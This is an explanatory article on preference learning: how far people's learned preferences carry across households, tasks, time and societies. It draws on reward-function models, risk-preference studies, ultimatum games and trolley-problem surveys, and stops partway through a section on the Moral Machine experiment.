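# Which Learned Human Preferences Hold Across Contexts and Which Are Local

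## What it means for a preference to hold in another context

Preference learning is a branch of artificial intelligence in which a system learns what people want from their choices, ratings or behaviour, instead of following rules written by a programmer. The people it learns from always live in a particular setting, and their preferences may not hold in another. For example, a household robot might spend a year in one home and learn to clear its owner's shoes out of the hallway and to keep knives away from the children. If it moves to another home, the knife lesson probably still applies, but the shoe lesson may not, since the new family might line up its shoes in the hallway on purpose. Even the knife lesson may not apply if the child in the new home is fifteen and cooks dinner twice a week.

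Language models, the systems behind chatbots, raise the same problem on a larger scale. Gârbacea (2026) points out in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* that a few thousand people supply the preference judgments for models that billions use.

### Preferences, values, norms and conventions

A preference is a disposition to choose or approve one option over another. Observers can't see it directly, so they infer it from choices, ratings or behaviour. A value is a general concern, such as safety or honesty, that explains many particular preferences. A parent who locks up the knives and keeps the stair gate shut shows two preferences that probably reflect one value, safety. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar definition.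 It also distinguishes a person's value system, which is how much weight they give each value, from the grounding of a value, which is what counts as serving that value in a given domain.

A norm is a group's shared rule about what is appropriate, required or forbidden. Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues (2025), in *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures*, stress that such rules are informal, unlike laws. Researchers use the word loosely. *Appropriateness ratings of everyday behaviors in the United States* says it can refer to regular behaviour, expectations about others, sanctions or ideas about how one should behave, and notes that survey ratings of appropriateness measure only the last of these. People can rate littering as wrong and still litter. A convention is a norm that could have been different and is binding because the group follows it, like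 driving on the left. The shoe rule looks like a convention, but whether people treat such rules differently from moral ones is a question for experiment.

A context is the situation, task, society or period in which someone expresses a preference. The situation changes when someone turns on the stove. The task changes when a household robot goes from tidying to cooking, or when a chatbot user who wanted a brief summary asks for a story. Moving abroad changes the society, and the period changes even for a robot that stays in one home, for example as a toddler there grows up. A preference is portable if it still predicts what people want after such a change, and local if it does so only in the context where the system learned it or in similar ones. Transfer means using a preference learned in one context to choose actions in another.

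### Three strengths of portability

The easiest check is to compare people's choices. If both families keep their knives in a locked drawer, the robot can repeat what it did before.

People may also rank all the options in the same order, say locked drawer over high shelf over kitchen counter. This is a stronger finding than a shared first choice, because the robot can then choose the high shelf in a home that has no lockable drawer.

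Sometimes only the underlying weights carry over, while the choice and the order of the options both change. Both families may care about a child's safety four times as much as about a cook's convenience, but the family with the teenager leaves the knives on the counter because they pose little danger to a fifteen-year-old. This is the weakest form of portability in terms of behaviour, but it may apply across the widest range of contexts, provided the system can work out what each option would mean in the new home.

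### Scoring outcomes and predicting choices

To speak of weights at all, one needs a formula. The common one adds up an outcome's features, the measurable aspects of it to which a preference gives weight:

$$U(s,c)=\sum_{i=1}^{m} w_i\,\phi_i(s,c)$$

Here $s$ is the outcome (knives on the counter), $c$ is the context (a home with a toddler) and $m$ is the number of features. The term $\phi_i(s,c)$ is how much of feature $i$ the outcome has in that context, such as how far the knives are from a child's reach. The weight $w_i$ is positive if the person wants more of feature $i$ and negative if they want less, and $U$ is the total score. A formula that scores outcomes this way is called a reward function. This one expresses the weights-only form of portability, because the context $c$ appears in the features but not in the weights. If the weights also change with the context, little carries over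 except the list of features.

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues give a small example with a driver who cares about time and fuel. The city route takes 1.8 units of time and uses 2.0 units of fuel; the highway takes 2.1 and uses 1.2. Time counts double for this driver, so the city route scores −5.6 and the highway −5.4, and the driver chooses the highway even though it is slower. If congestion eases and the city route's fuel use drops to 1.5, its score rises to −5.1 and the driver switches. The preference for the highway is therefore local, but an observer who knows that time counts double can predict the switch. The weight of two is meaningful only for the units in which time and fuel are measured here.

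Real people do not always pick the higher-scoring option. The Bradley-Terry model, which most work on preference learning uses in some form, turns scores into probabilities:

$$P(a \succ b \mid c)=\frac{e^{\beta U(a,c)}}{e^{\beta U(a,c)}+e^{\beta U(b,c)}}$$

The left side is the probability that a person chooses option $a$ over option $b$ in context $c$. On the right, $e$ is about 2.718, and $\beta$, which is zero or more, sets how closely choices follow scores. The person picks at random when $\beta$ is zero and nearly always picks the higher-scoring option when $\beta$ is high. With $\beta=1$, an option that leads by one point has a 73 per cent chance of being chosen, and one that leads by two points has an 88 per cent chance.

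Only the difference between scores affects the result, so adding ten points to every score changes nothing. *ResponseRank* (2025) points out that if people compared poems with poems and code with code, but never a poem with a piece of code, their answers give no basis for scoring one against the other. Similarly, a robot that has learned the best way to tidy and the best way to cook may not be able to choose which to do first.

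Inconsistent choices can be more informative than consistent ones. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) proved that perfectly consistent comparisons reveal only the order of the options, even with infinite data. Comparisons with Bradley-Terry noise also reveal how far apart the options are, because choices between nearly equal options split almost evenly. This result depends heavily on the noise having exactly that form, and human choices are unlikely to fit it perfectly.

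### Why two groups choose differently

Suppose the new family does leave its shoes in the hallway. It may weight values differently from the first owner, caring less about a clear floor and more about getting out of the door quickly.

The two households may instead agree on what matters and disagree about the facts. The first owner believes that street shoes carry harmful germs into the house, and the new family doubts it. Both care about health, but people score the outcomes they expect, so the two households assign different feature values to wearing shoes indoors. Good evidence about germs could end this disagreement, but it wouldn't change a difference in weights.

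Customs are another source of difference. One family makes its home welcoming with a bare hallway, the other with a row of slippers for guests. In *Cross-Cultural Differences and Similarities in Human Value Instantiation* (2018), Hanel, Maio and colleagues asked people, mostly students, in Brazil, India and the United Kingdom to list situations in which a given value matters. For "protecting the environment", 21 of 34 Brazilian respondents mentioned putting rubbish in a bin, compared with 3 per cent of Indian respondents. In a follow-up, Brazilian and British students saw concrete examples and picked the value each one served. Both groups clearly favoured the intended value for 86 of 137 examples, and the examples included many that had come mainly from the other country. So people can think of different customs and still recognise each other's as serving the same end. The evidence is modest,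 however, because few of the national differences were large and the researchers judged the Indian answers, written in English, to be of low quality.

The remaining source is saliency, which is how much a feature matters in a given context, as distinct from how much the person cares about the underlying value. *Context Matters* (Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu, 2025) gives the example of a kitchen robot that can pass over a cold stove but should keep its distance from a hot one, though its owner cares equally about safety in both cases. Likewise, shoes left in a hallway matter less if it is wide enough that nobody trips on them. The paper's remedy, "calibrated features", rescales each feature to suit the context before the weights are applied.

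Only the first of these four changes $w_i$. Beliefs, customs and saliency affect choices through $\phi_i$. Someone watching choices sees only the product of the two, so a weight of 4 on a feature at half strength gives the same score as a weight of 2 at full strength. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) proves more generally that comparison probabilities alone are not enough to separate how much people value the options from how much attention they pay to the difference, or from their default leanings. More data of the same kind or a larger model would not solve this problem.

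### A worked example: the shoes and the school bag

Similarly, either a value or a custom could explain the same choices. In the first home, two features now matter. The first, $\phi_1$, is 1 when the walkway is clear and 0 otherwise, and it serves the value of safety. The second, $\phi_2$, is 1 when there are no street shoes indoors and 0 otherwise, and it stands for a local custom. Each evening, the robot offers to carry the shoes from the hallway to the porch, and the owner accepts 88 per cent of the time.

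With $\beta=1$, that rate implies that carrying the shoes out scores two points higher than the alternative. Carrying them out raises both features by 1, so the robot has learned only that $w_1+w_2=2$. This is consistent with an owner who cares only about tripping or one who cares only about the custom. The table gives the share of offers each kind of owner would accept.

| The robot's offer | Change in $\phi_1$ | Change in $\phi_2$ | Safety only: $w=(2,0)$ | Custom only: $w=(0,2)$ | Both: $w=(1,1)$ |
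|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry shoes from hallway to porch | 1 | 1 | 88% | 88% | 88% |
| Move a school bag out of the hallway | 1 | 0 | 88% | 50% | 73% |
| Carry shoes from an indoor cupboard to porch | 0 | 1 | 50% | 88% | 73% |

Data from another thousand evenings of shoes in the hallway would make the estimate of the sum more precise, but wouldn't show how much of it comes from the walkway and how much from the shoes. The robot can find out by offering to move a school bag left in the hallway. If the owner is just as keen to have the bag moved, the concern was the walkway, and in the next home the robot should look out for bags and cables and leave shoes alone when they are out of the way. If the owner accepts the offer only half the time, the robot has learned a house rule about shoes.

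Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, prove that what feedback can reveal about a reward function's weights depends on which differences in features the available options can produce. If an environment never varies two features separately, several sets of weights fit even unlimited, error-free feedback. A second environment that does vary them separately rules some of those sets out. Skalse and colleagues find a more severe limit for reward functions that depend on where an action leads. If the same actions have different effects in the new environment, many kinds of training data put essentially no constraint on the learned reward there.

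The bag is also limited as evidence, because it shows what the first owner cares about, and the new family are different people. Whether they care as much about a clear floor as the owner does depends on how much people vary.

### Reading comparisons between groups

Variation in a preference can be split into variation between groups, which is the spread of the groups' averages, and variation within groups, which is the spread of individuals around their own group's average. *Worldwide divergence of values* uses both, comparing each country's mean with the global mean and each person's rating with their country's mean. Say four people in one town rate the appropriateness of wearing shoes indoors at 1, 2, 4 and 5 on a six-point scale, and four in another town rate it at 2, 3, 5 and 6. The town means are 3 and 4, each half a point from the overall mean of 3.5, so the between-group variance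 is 0.5², or 0.25. The squared gaps between residents and their own town's mean average 2.5. Differences between the towns therefore account for 0.25 out of 2.75, or about 9 per cent of the variation.

Real figures for values are similar. Hanel and colleagues cite earlier research in which country of origin explained, on average, 2 to 12 per cent of the differences between individuals. A robot that knew only its new family's nationality would therefore know little about that family's values. But these figures are for abstract values, and the same may not be true of rules about shoes.

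Witte, Stanciu and Boehnke (2020), in *A New Empirical Approach to Intercultural Comparisons of Value Preferences*, argue that averages alone can also mislead, and propose comparing whole distributions instead. A town where everyone answers 3 or 4 can have the same mean as a town where half answer 1 and half answer 6, even though nobody in the second town gave an answer close to that mean.

The same arithmetic applies to one person over time. The intraclass correlation is the share of all variation that lies between people, and the rest is variation within each person from one survey to the next. *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults* uses 11 years of data on 10,860 adults and reports correlations between 0.45 and 0.59, depending on the personal value measured. Roughly half the variation was therefore within individuals, and some of that was presumably survey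 error.

Correlation measures whether two groups' ratings rise and fall together. It runs from −1 (opposite patterns) through 0 (no linear relation) to 1 (a perfect match in pattern). A rank correlation does the same using only each item's place in the order. Eriksson and colleagues asked what people would object to in 150 combinations of behaviour and situation, such as laughing out loud in a library. They then split societies into two halves by how much people prioritise protecting individuals over group loyalty, authority and purity. The correlation between the halves was 0.96 for seeing a behaviour as vulgar and 0.92 for seeing it as inconsiderate.

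These high correlations ignore any constant shift between societies. If one society rates every behaviour exactly one point less appropriate than another does, the correlation is still 1, even though a behaviour that scores 4 (mildly appropriate) in one scores 3 (mildly inappropriate) in the other. A high correlation over 150 very different items is also weak evidence that two societies agree on the order of items with similar ratings, and a robot often has to choose between such items.

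All of this assumes measurement invariance, which means that a questionnaire measures the same thing in the same way in every group compared. *Exchange and Communal Orientations (ECO) scale* sets out its levels for a comparison of Poles and Americans. Configural invariance means that the same questions cluster together in each group. Metric invariance adds that each question is tied to the underlying attitude equally strongly in every group, which makes it fair to compare correlations between groups. Scalar invariance adds that people with the same underlying attitude give the same answers on average regardless of their group, which is necessary for a fair comparison of group means.

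Cross-cultural surveys often don't reach the last level. On their scale of moral priorities, Eriksson and colleagues found the same clustering across societies but not full invariance, and they advise caution in comparing countries. Scores run from −1.9 in Ethiopia to 1.3 in Sweden, and some of that gap may come from differences in how people in each country read the questions.

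## Experiments on one person's preferences across tasks and over time

Comparing groups makes sense only if each person's preferences are stable enough to measure. Psychologists and economists have tested this most thoroughly for risk preference, a person's willingness to choose options that might turn out badly. If risk preference holds across tasks and over time, someone who takes big risks in laboratory gambles should also take big risks when investing, and should still do so a year later.

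Researchers measure risk preference in three ways. Attitude questions ask how willing people are to take risks, in general or in one area of life. In behaviour reports, people say how much they do risky things, such as how many cigarettes they smoke a day. In behavioural tasks, people make choices, usually for real money. In the balloon task, for example, they earn a little more each time they pump a simulated balloon, but they get nothing for that balloon if it bursts.

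### Thirty-nine measures of the same people

For *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits* (2017), Frey, Pedroni and colleagues had 1,507 adults aged 20 to 36 in Basel and Berlin spend a day completing 39 measures of risk preference: 22 of attitude, 8 of reported behaviour and 9 from behavioural tasks. They adjusted for age, sex and city, then correlated the measures. On average, the behavioural measures correlated at only 0.08 with each other and 0.06 with the attitude measures.

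A correlation of 0.08 between tasks is weak. If scores follow a bell curve, the person who takes more risk in one task, out of two picked at random, will also take more risk in another about 53 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent by chance. The attitude questions correlated with each other at 0.20, which raises the figure to only 56 per cent.

Frey and colleagues then looked for a general factor, a single score per person that captures what many measures have in common, as general intelligence does for mental tests. They found one, which they called R. R and seven narrower factors together explained 31 per cent of the variation in the 39 measures, and R accounted for 61 per cent of that, or about 19 per cent of the total. R explained some of the variation in attitudes and in reported behaviour such as smoking, but almost none in the behavioural tasks. So people seem to have a general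 taste for risk, but their choices in laboratory tasks barely reflect it.

Five of the seven narrower factors correspond to areas of life: health, money, leisure, traffic and work. The other two are impulsivity and choices between lotteries. Someone can therefore smoke heavily and still keep all their savings in the bank. Frey and colleagues suggest that people may see different risks and benefits in different areas. If so, this person would have the same weights in the scoring formula everywhere but different feature values.

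More recent work also supports asking specific questions rather than general ones. Asp, Abed and Millroth (2026), in *General risk preference comes up short when predicting risk-taking frequency*, asked 760 people how often they took various everyday risks. Attitudes to health risks and social risks helped predict the answers, as did impulsivity and sensation seeking. Once the model included these, general risk preference added nothing useful. This conflicts less with the finding of a general factor than it might seem, because the 39 measures behind R already included scales for impulsivity and sensation seeking.

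### Months and years later

Six months after the first session, 109 of the participants in Basel and Berlin repeated all the measures. R was very stable, with a correlation of 0.85 between the two sessions, but the correlations for the behavioural tasks averaged only 0.46.

*A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity* (Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) is the largest review so far, combining 358 measures from long-running surveys of 579,114 people. Its main statistic is reliability, the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people rather than random error.

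| Kind of measure | Agreement within kind, Frey and colleagues | Agreement within kind, Bagaïni and colleagues | Six-month retest, Frey and colleagues | Reliability, Bagaïni and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attitude questions | 0.20 | 0.41 | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| Behaviour reports | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| Behavioural tasks | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.46 | 0.25 |

In the review, different kinds of measures correlated with each other at about 0.1 or less. Reliability also varied widely around the averages. Among reports of behaviour, it was 0.91 for smoking but 0.18 for ethical risks. Retest correlations fell as the time between surveys grew, and attitudes were most stable in middle age. As in comparisons between societies, a correlation can be high even if everyone has changed in the same way, for example by becoming more cautious.

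Preferences can also change within days. *Time-varying risk and time preferences* (2022) reports daily measurements of 2,266 people in which risk aversion and patience shifted with the daily change in COVID-19 hospital admissions.

A preference can be stable over time without carrying over to other tasks. *A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing 20 Years of Evidence*, which covers 220 studies, finds a retest correlation of 0.54 for the balloon task but little or no agreement between it and other measures of risk-taking.

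### Choosing one bet and putting a higher price on the other

The same person can look bold in one task and cautious in another. One explanation is that people partly construct their preferences while answering, so how they are asked affects what they answer. The classic evidence is Lichtenstein and Slovic's *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions* (1971).

First, 173 male students looked at pairs of imaginary bets. Each pair had a fairly safe bet and a long shot that were worth about the same on average. In one pair, the safer bet offered a 99 per cent chance of winning $4 and a 1 per cent chance of losing $1. The long shot offered a 33 per cent chance of winning $16 and a 67 per cent chance of losing $2. The students picked the bet they would rather play and rated how strongly they preferred it.

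After about an hour of other work, the students saw the bets again, one at a time. They imagined owning a ticket for each bet and named the lowest price they would sell it for. Anyone with a stable preference should ask more for the bet they had chosen.

Over six pairs of bets, the students chose the safer bet 51 per cent of the time but priced it higher only 12 per cent of the time. After choosing the safer bet, they priced the long shot higher 83 per cent of the time. They made the opposite reversal, choosing the long shot and then pricing the safer bet higher, after only 6 per cent of long-shot choices. Of the 173 students, 127 reversed every time they had chosen the safer bet.

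Lichtenstein and Slovic argued that people process the same information differently in the two tasks. To set a price, people start from the amount they could win and adjust it down, usually by too little, which inflates the price of a long shot. A choice between two bets has no such starting point, so the odds matter more. Asking for a price therefore raises the saliency of the prize, in the sense used earlier.

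*Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling* (Lichtenstein and Slovic, 1972) reports the same effect among people gambling their own money in a Las Vegas casino. Players chose the safer of two favourable bets 229 times, and in 185 of these cases (81 per cent) they later put a higher price on the riskier bet.

Slovic's *The Construction of Preference* reviews later experiments that support the explanation. When the prizes were things like cinema passes or dinners instead of money, reversals fell from 41 to 24 per cent, presumably because such prizes do not translate directly into a price. Slovic concludes that people often construct preferences while answering. But two of the studies he cites eliminated reversals in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency.

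### How much could noise explain?

A sceptic could reply that people have stable preferences and the tasks measure them badly. Random error does shrink correlations, by a known amount:

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{\rho_x\,\rho_y}$$

Here $r_{\text{true}}$ is the correlation that error-free measures would show, and $\rho_x$ and $\rho_y$ are the reliabilities of the two measures.

Suppose two tasks measure the same disposition, so the true correlation is 1. In each task, real differences between people contribute a variance of 1 and random error adds 3. Each task's scores then have a total variance of 4 and a reliability of 1/4, or 0.25, the review's figure for behavioural tasks. The two sets of scores share only the real differences, so their covariance is 1 and the observed correlation is 1/√(4 × 4), or 0.25. Testing more people would not raise it. Averaging four sessions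 of each task would cut the error variance to 0.75 and raise the correlation to 1/1.75, or 0.57.

Reversing the formula gives a rough estimate of how much noise could be lowering the observed correlations. In the review, behavioural tasks correlated with each other at 0.20, and dividing by 0.25 gives a true correlation of 0.80, so noise could explain most of their disagreement. It explains much less of the gap between tasks and attitude questions, where even an observed correlation of 0.1 rises only to 0.1/√(0.61 × 0.25), or 0.26.

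Bokern, Linde and colleagues (2023), in *The Convergent and External Validity of Risk Preference Elicitation Methods*, found a similar pattern after correcting more carefully for measurement error, using repeated measurements in a study of 4,282 Dutch adults. The correction raised correlations among the behavioural tasks from 0.20–0.45 to 0.30–0.88, but raised those between the tasks and attitude questions only from 0.09–0.26 to 0.11–0.39. The study also compared the measures with real behaviour, much of it taken from official records. Each attitude question was related to at least six of seven kinds of behaviour, such as owning investments or being self-employed, while no behavioural task was related to more than three.

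The correction raises correlations less when the tasks are more varied. For the tasks in Basel and Berlin, dividing the correlation of 0.08 by the retest correlation of 0.46 gives only 0.17. Frey and colleagues corrected each pair separately and still found a clear gap between the tasks and the other measures.

Noise may also produce some preference reversals. In *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise*, O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues (2026) point out that choices and prices can differ in how noisy they are. If everyone prefers the long shot but chooses carelessly and prices carefully, nearly half will choose the safer bet, but almost nobody will price it higher. Allowing for this, they found that about 80 per cent of 323 earlier experiments were statistically consistent with stable preferences.

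This test is lenient, however, because it uses only group totals. In newer data, the same researchers linked each person's choices to that person's prices. Assuming bell-shaped noise, they rejected the hypothesis of stable preferences in roughly 80 per cent of 84 sets of comparisons. People were more cautious when choosing in about half the sets and more cautious when pricing in the other half.

The noise account also fits the 1971 experiment poorly. If noise makes people pick the option they like less at most half the time, the students' totals imply that they preferred the long shot in at least three-quarters of cases, yet picked the safer bet in more than a third of those cases. People who choose that erratically should feel close to indifferent. But the students rated the strength of their preferences at 2.94 on average, on a scale from 1 (slight) to 4 (very strong), and their ratings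 were just as high when they reversed.

Some people also showed the same inconsistency repeatedly. One student whom Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed had chosen the safer bet over the long shot all three times, but he priced the safer bet at 400 points each time and the long shot at 500, 650 and 550.

The most likely explanation for preference reversals is a mixture of noisy evaluation and overpricing of long shots. *Preference Reversals* (Alós-Ferrer, Granić and colleagues, 2015) found that people took longer over choices that ended in reversals, and attributes the pattern to both causes.

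### Learning about a person from a single task

A person's behaviour in one task reflects a mixture of lasting disposition, the effects of that task and random error. A system that observes the same task more times can average out the error, but it can't separate the person's disposition from the task's effects. Observing a second task would help, as would asking the person directly about the new task, since attitude questions predicted real behaviour better than laboratory tasks did.

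Asking someone the same question again later can also show a learner that the person is inconsistent, though it can't by itself show whether they were tired or had changed their mind. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked 404 people over three to five sessions which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. Depending on the case, people changed their answer to the same question about 6 to 20 per cent of the time, and more often when the case was difficult. Simple models trained on these answers made more errors for the people who changed theirs most often.

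When a learner has data from only one task, the best linear prediction for another task multiplies the person's distance from the average, in standard deviations, by the correlation between the two tasks. At a correlation of 0.08, someone two standard deviations bolder than average in one of the Basel and Berlin tasks should be only 0.16 standard deviations bolder than average in another. The learner's first guess in a new task should therefore stay close to the average person's preference, which may differ between societies.

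## Experiments that put the same choice to people in many societies

A learner that falls back on the average person's preference has to decide whose average to use. To find out how much averages differ, researchers give the same task to people in different societies. Both the direction of a preference (which option people favour) and its size (how strongly they favour it) matter when interpreting the results, because the direction can hold across societies while the size varies. For example, people in two countries may both judge a deliberate injury more harshly than an accidental one, but the gap may be wide in one country and barely noticeable in the other.

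### Dividing a day's wages

In the ultimatum game, a proposer receives a sum of money and offers part of it to a responder. If the responder accepts, each keeps their share. If the responder refuses, neither gets anything. University students, the players in nearly all the early experiments, most often offer half and refuse offers of 20 per cent about half the time. A responder who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero, and a proposer who expected this would offer almost nothing.

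Henrich, Boyd and colleagues (2005), in *"Economic man" in cross-cultural perspective*, ran the game in 15 small-scale societies of foragers, herders and farmers. The 564 pairs of anonymous players each played once, for stakes of at least a day's wages. The table gives results for eight of the societies.

| Society | Pairs | Mean offer | Offers refused | Offers of 20% or less refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
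| Lamalera, Indonesia | 19 | 57% | 4 of 20 (invented offers) | 3 of 8 (invented offers) |
| Aché, Paraguay | 51 | 48% | 0 of 51 | 0 of 2 |
| Orma, Kenya | 56 | 44% | 2 of 56 | none made |
| Au, Papua New Guinea | 30 | 43% | 8 of 30 | 1 of 1 |
| Gnau, Papua New Guinea | 25 | 38% | 10 of 25 | 3 of 6 |
| Tsimane, Bolivia | 70 | 37% | 0 of 70 | 0 of 5 |
| Hadza, Tanzania | 55 | 33% | 13 of 55 | 9 of 21 |
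| Machiguenga, Peru | 21 | 26% | 1 of 21 | 1 of 10 |

Offering the smallest possible amount was uncommon in all 15 societies, but almost everything else varied. The Tsimane accepted every offer, although nearly half were for 30 per cent or less, while the Hadza refused many low ones. The Au and Gnau refused offers of more than half about as often as they refused smaller ones. A system that had learned from students that a larger share is always more welcome would be wrong about the Au and Gnau.

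Differences in procedure probably don't explain the variation in offers. The same researcher used the same instructions with the Machiguenga, the Mapuche of Chile and students in Los Angeles, and the mean offers were 26, 34 and 48 per cent. Groups that live close together can also differ. The Achuar and Quichua of one part of Ecuador mix and intermarry, and the researcher there paired them at random, so proposers from both groups faced the same chance of refusal. The Achuar offered 43 per cent on average and the Quichua 25.

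Two rankings predicted a society's mean offer. One was how much people's livelihood depends on cooperating with others outside their immediate family ($C$). The other was market integration ($M$), which combined how often people buy and sell with the size of their settlements and the complexity of their politics. The fitted equation is:

$$\text{mean offer}=0.261+0.021\,C+0.012\,M$$

For the Orma, with $C=2$ and $M=9.25$, this gives a mean offer of 41 per cent, close to the actual 44. For the Machiguenga, with $C=1$ and $M=4.5$, it gives 34 per cent, well above the actual 26. The two rankings account for 47 per cent of the variance in mean offers between societies.

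That is a lot for two numbers, but they are rough. The fieldworkers produced most of the rankings by standing in a line and swapping places until everyone agreed on the order of the groups they had studied. Henrich and colleagues also could not tell whether markets make people offer more or people who already share readily are more likely to take part in markets.

The link with markets also largely disappears within societies. People who worked for wages or grew crops for sale did not consistently offer more than their neighbours, and people in Tsimane villages closer to the market town did not consistently offer more than those in villages farther away. A system could use market integration to estimate a society's average offer, but not to predict how its members' offers differ. Group membership explained only about 12 per cent of the variation in individual offers, which is at the top of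 the range reported earlier for national differences in values.

### One set of rules, several situations

An offer in the ultimatum game reflects both generosity and fear of refusal. The dictator game removes the fear of refusal, because the responder has to take whatever the proposer gives. In this version the Orma gave 31 per cent of the stake, the Hadza 20 and the Tsimane 32, which is 70, 60 and 86 per cent of what the same groups offered in the ultimatum game. The Hadza, who often refused offers in the ultimatum game, cut their offers most, and the Tsimane, who never refused, cut theirs least. With only three societies this is suggestive at best, but it fits the idea that part of the variation in offers comes from beliefs about other people rather than concern for them.

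Players in different societies also likened the same game to different situations from their own lives. In a public goods game, players put money into a common pot, the experimenter increases it, and everyone gets an equal share. The Orma called this "the harambee game", after the collections their communities hold to build a road or a school. Wealthier households are supposed to give more to a real harambee, and wealthier Orma gave more in the experiment. In the ultimatum game, which did not remind them of a harambee, wealth made no difference to their offers.

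Among the Au and Gnau, accepting a large gift creates a debt that the giver can call in later, perhaps at a bad time. A generous offer may therefore carry an obligation there that it doesn't carry in Pittsburgh. The experiment cannot separate the effect of this obligation from a real difference in how much people value the offer's other features.

Such parallels are persuasive but easy to find once the results are known. In one case the researcher supplied the parallel himself, by comparing the game to how the Aché share the fat of hunted animals when he explained it to them. This may have encouraged their even splits. The stakes were real throughout, but a single anonymous exchange is unusual in a small village, and people may treat a neighbour they will see tomorrow quite differently.

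### Sacrificing one person to save five

Researchers can't give people real life-and-death choices, so they ask about imaginary cases. The best known are trolley problems, in which killing one person would save several others. In *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020) asked 70,000 website visitors about three versions. In each, a runaway boxcar is about to kill five people.

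In Switch, a bystander can divert a boxcar heading towards five people onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In Loop, the side track leads back towards the five, and the boxcar stops only because it hits the person on that track. In Footbridge, the bystander has to push a large person off a bridge into the boxcar's path. Averaged over countries, 81 per cent of respondents chose the sacrifice in Switch, 72 per cent in Loop and 51 per cent in Footbridge. The order was the same in all 42 countries.

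A system that learned this order in Brazil could therefore predict the same order in Japan, but not the same level of support. Average support for pushing in Footbridge is close to half, so a modest difference between countries can change which side has the majority. Because the order is based on percentages, it doesn't show that every person in a country ranks the three cases this way.

The gap between Switch and Loop was similar in the countries with the most respondents. This is what we would expect if countries differed only by chance, because random error shrinks as samples grow. The gap between Loop and Footbridge varied more among these countries, so culture probably affects how strongly people object to pushing.

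Support for the sacrifice tended to be higher in countries with more relational mobility, which is how easily people can form new relationships. Across 23 countries, the correlation was between 0.56 and 0.67, depending on the case. Awad and colleagues offer a plausible reason. Earlier studies, all in Western countries, found that people distrust those who would sacrifice one to save many, and losing friends does more harm where friends are hard to replace. If that is right, some of the difference between countries may be in what people are willing to say. However, the correlation came mostly from the Asian countries, which also differed widely from one another. Comparing China or Japan with the United States can exaggerate the gap between East and West, because support in China and Japan is among the lowest in Asia, while support in the United States is among the highest in the West.

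### Physical force and intention

Footbridge differs from Switch in two ways: the death is a means of saving the five rather than a side effect, and the bystander has to use physical force. An American experiment had separated the effects of these two differences, and Bago, Kovacs and colleagues (2022) repeated it with 27,502 people in 45 countries in *Situational factors shape moral judgements in the trolley dilemma*. Participants rated how acceptable the sacrifice was, from 1 to 9, in a trolley story and in a similar one about a speedboat. The table shows how many points the rating fell when the sacrifice required physical force.

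| Story and sample | Eastern countries | Southern countries | Western countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trolley, all exclusions | 0.85 | 1.10 | 0.59 |
| Trolley, including people who knew such dilemmas | 0.79 | 0.94 | 0.65 |
| Speedboat, all exclusions | 1.18 | 0.72 | 0.51 |
| Speedboat, including people who knew such dilemmas | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.71 |

The effect of force has the same direction in all twelve comparisons, but the regional differences in its size are much less consistent. Force mattered most to Southern respondents in the trolley story and to Eastern respondents in the speedboat story, and in the last row the three regions are nearly equal. One row is not enough to conclude that Eastern respondents object to force twice as much as Western ones, because it covers only one story and one way of choosing the sample.

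Ratings in all three regions were also lower when the death was a means rather than a side effect. It is less clear whether this factor and force reinforce each other everywhere. In Western countries, force lowered the trolley rating by 1.23 points more when the death was a means than when it was a side effect. This difference was 1.00 point in Southern countries and close to zero in Eastern ones.

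To decide whether such an effect exists, Bago and colleagues used Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit an effect with how well they fit no effect. They required a factor above 10. The Southern result was 9.4, just below the threshold, and the Eastern result, at 0.6, was inconclusive. They had aimed for 1,800 people per region but had only 690 Southern and 323 Eastern respondents left after exclusions. The Eastern result therefore leaves open whether the combination matters there. When the researchers excluded no one, they found strong evidence that it matters in Eastern countries, but only in the trolley story.

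The exclusions weaken the study as a whole because they removed 80.6 per cent of participants from the main analysis, many of whom had met such dilemmas before or had failed attention checks. But the effect of force appeared in every region with or without the exclusions, so its direction is one of the better-supported findings in this literature. The participants were mostly young, educated and online, so the result is weak evidence about societies like the Hadza or the Machiguenga.

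Bago and colleagues expected force and intention to matter more in collectivist countries, where people put more emphasis on the group, but the planned tests were inconclusive. Couto, Pilati and Kakinohana (2025), in *Understanding How Moral Judgments Vary Across Cultures*, had more success with other traits, using 57 samples from 23 countries. People generally found the sacrifice more acceptable when it took no physical force. Force made less difference in societies that scored higher on any of three traits:

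- mastery, which is the value of getting ahead by asserting oneself;
- dynamic externality, which combines belief in fate or a higher power with faith that effort pays;
- tightness, which means strict norms and little tolerance for people who break them.

A system deployed in a new country might use such scores to adjust the size of an effect it learned elsewhere. It should do this cautiously, because 23 countries is a small sample for distinguishing traits that may occur together.

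### What a self-driving car should do

The 42-country study used the Moral Machine, a website launched in 2016 to ask whom a self-driving car should spare when it cannot avoid killing someone. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) analysed 39.6 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. Visitors saw accidents in sets of 13 and chose between two possible outcomes for each accident.

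The accidents varied nine features: whether the victims were people or pets, how many there were, their age, sex, fitness and social status, whether they were passengers or pedestrians, whether they were crossing legally, and whether the car had to swerve. Because the features varied in many combinations, the researchers could estimate the effect of each one averaged over the others. The strongest preferences worldwide were for sparing people over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. When the choice was between young and old, respondents spared the young about 75 per cent of the time, a probability 0.49 higher than that of sparing the old.

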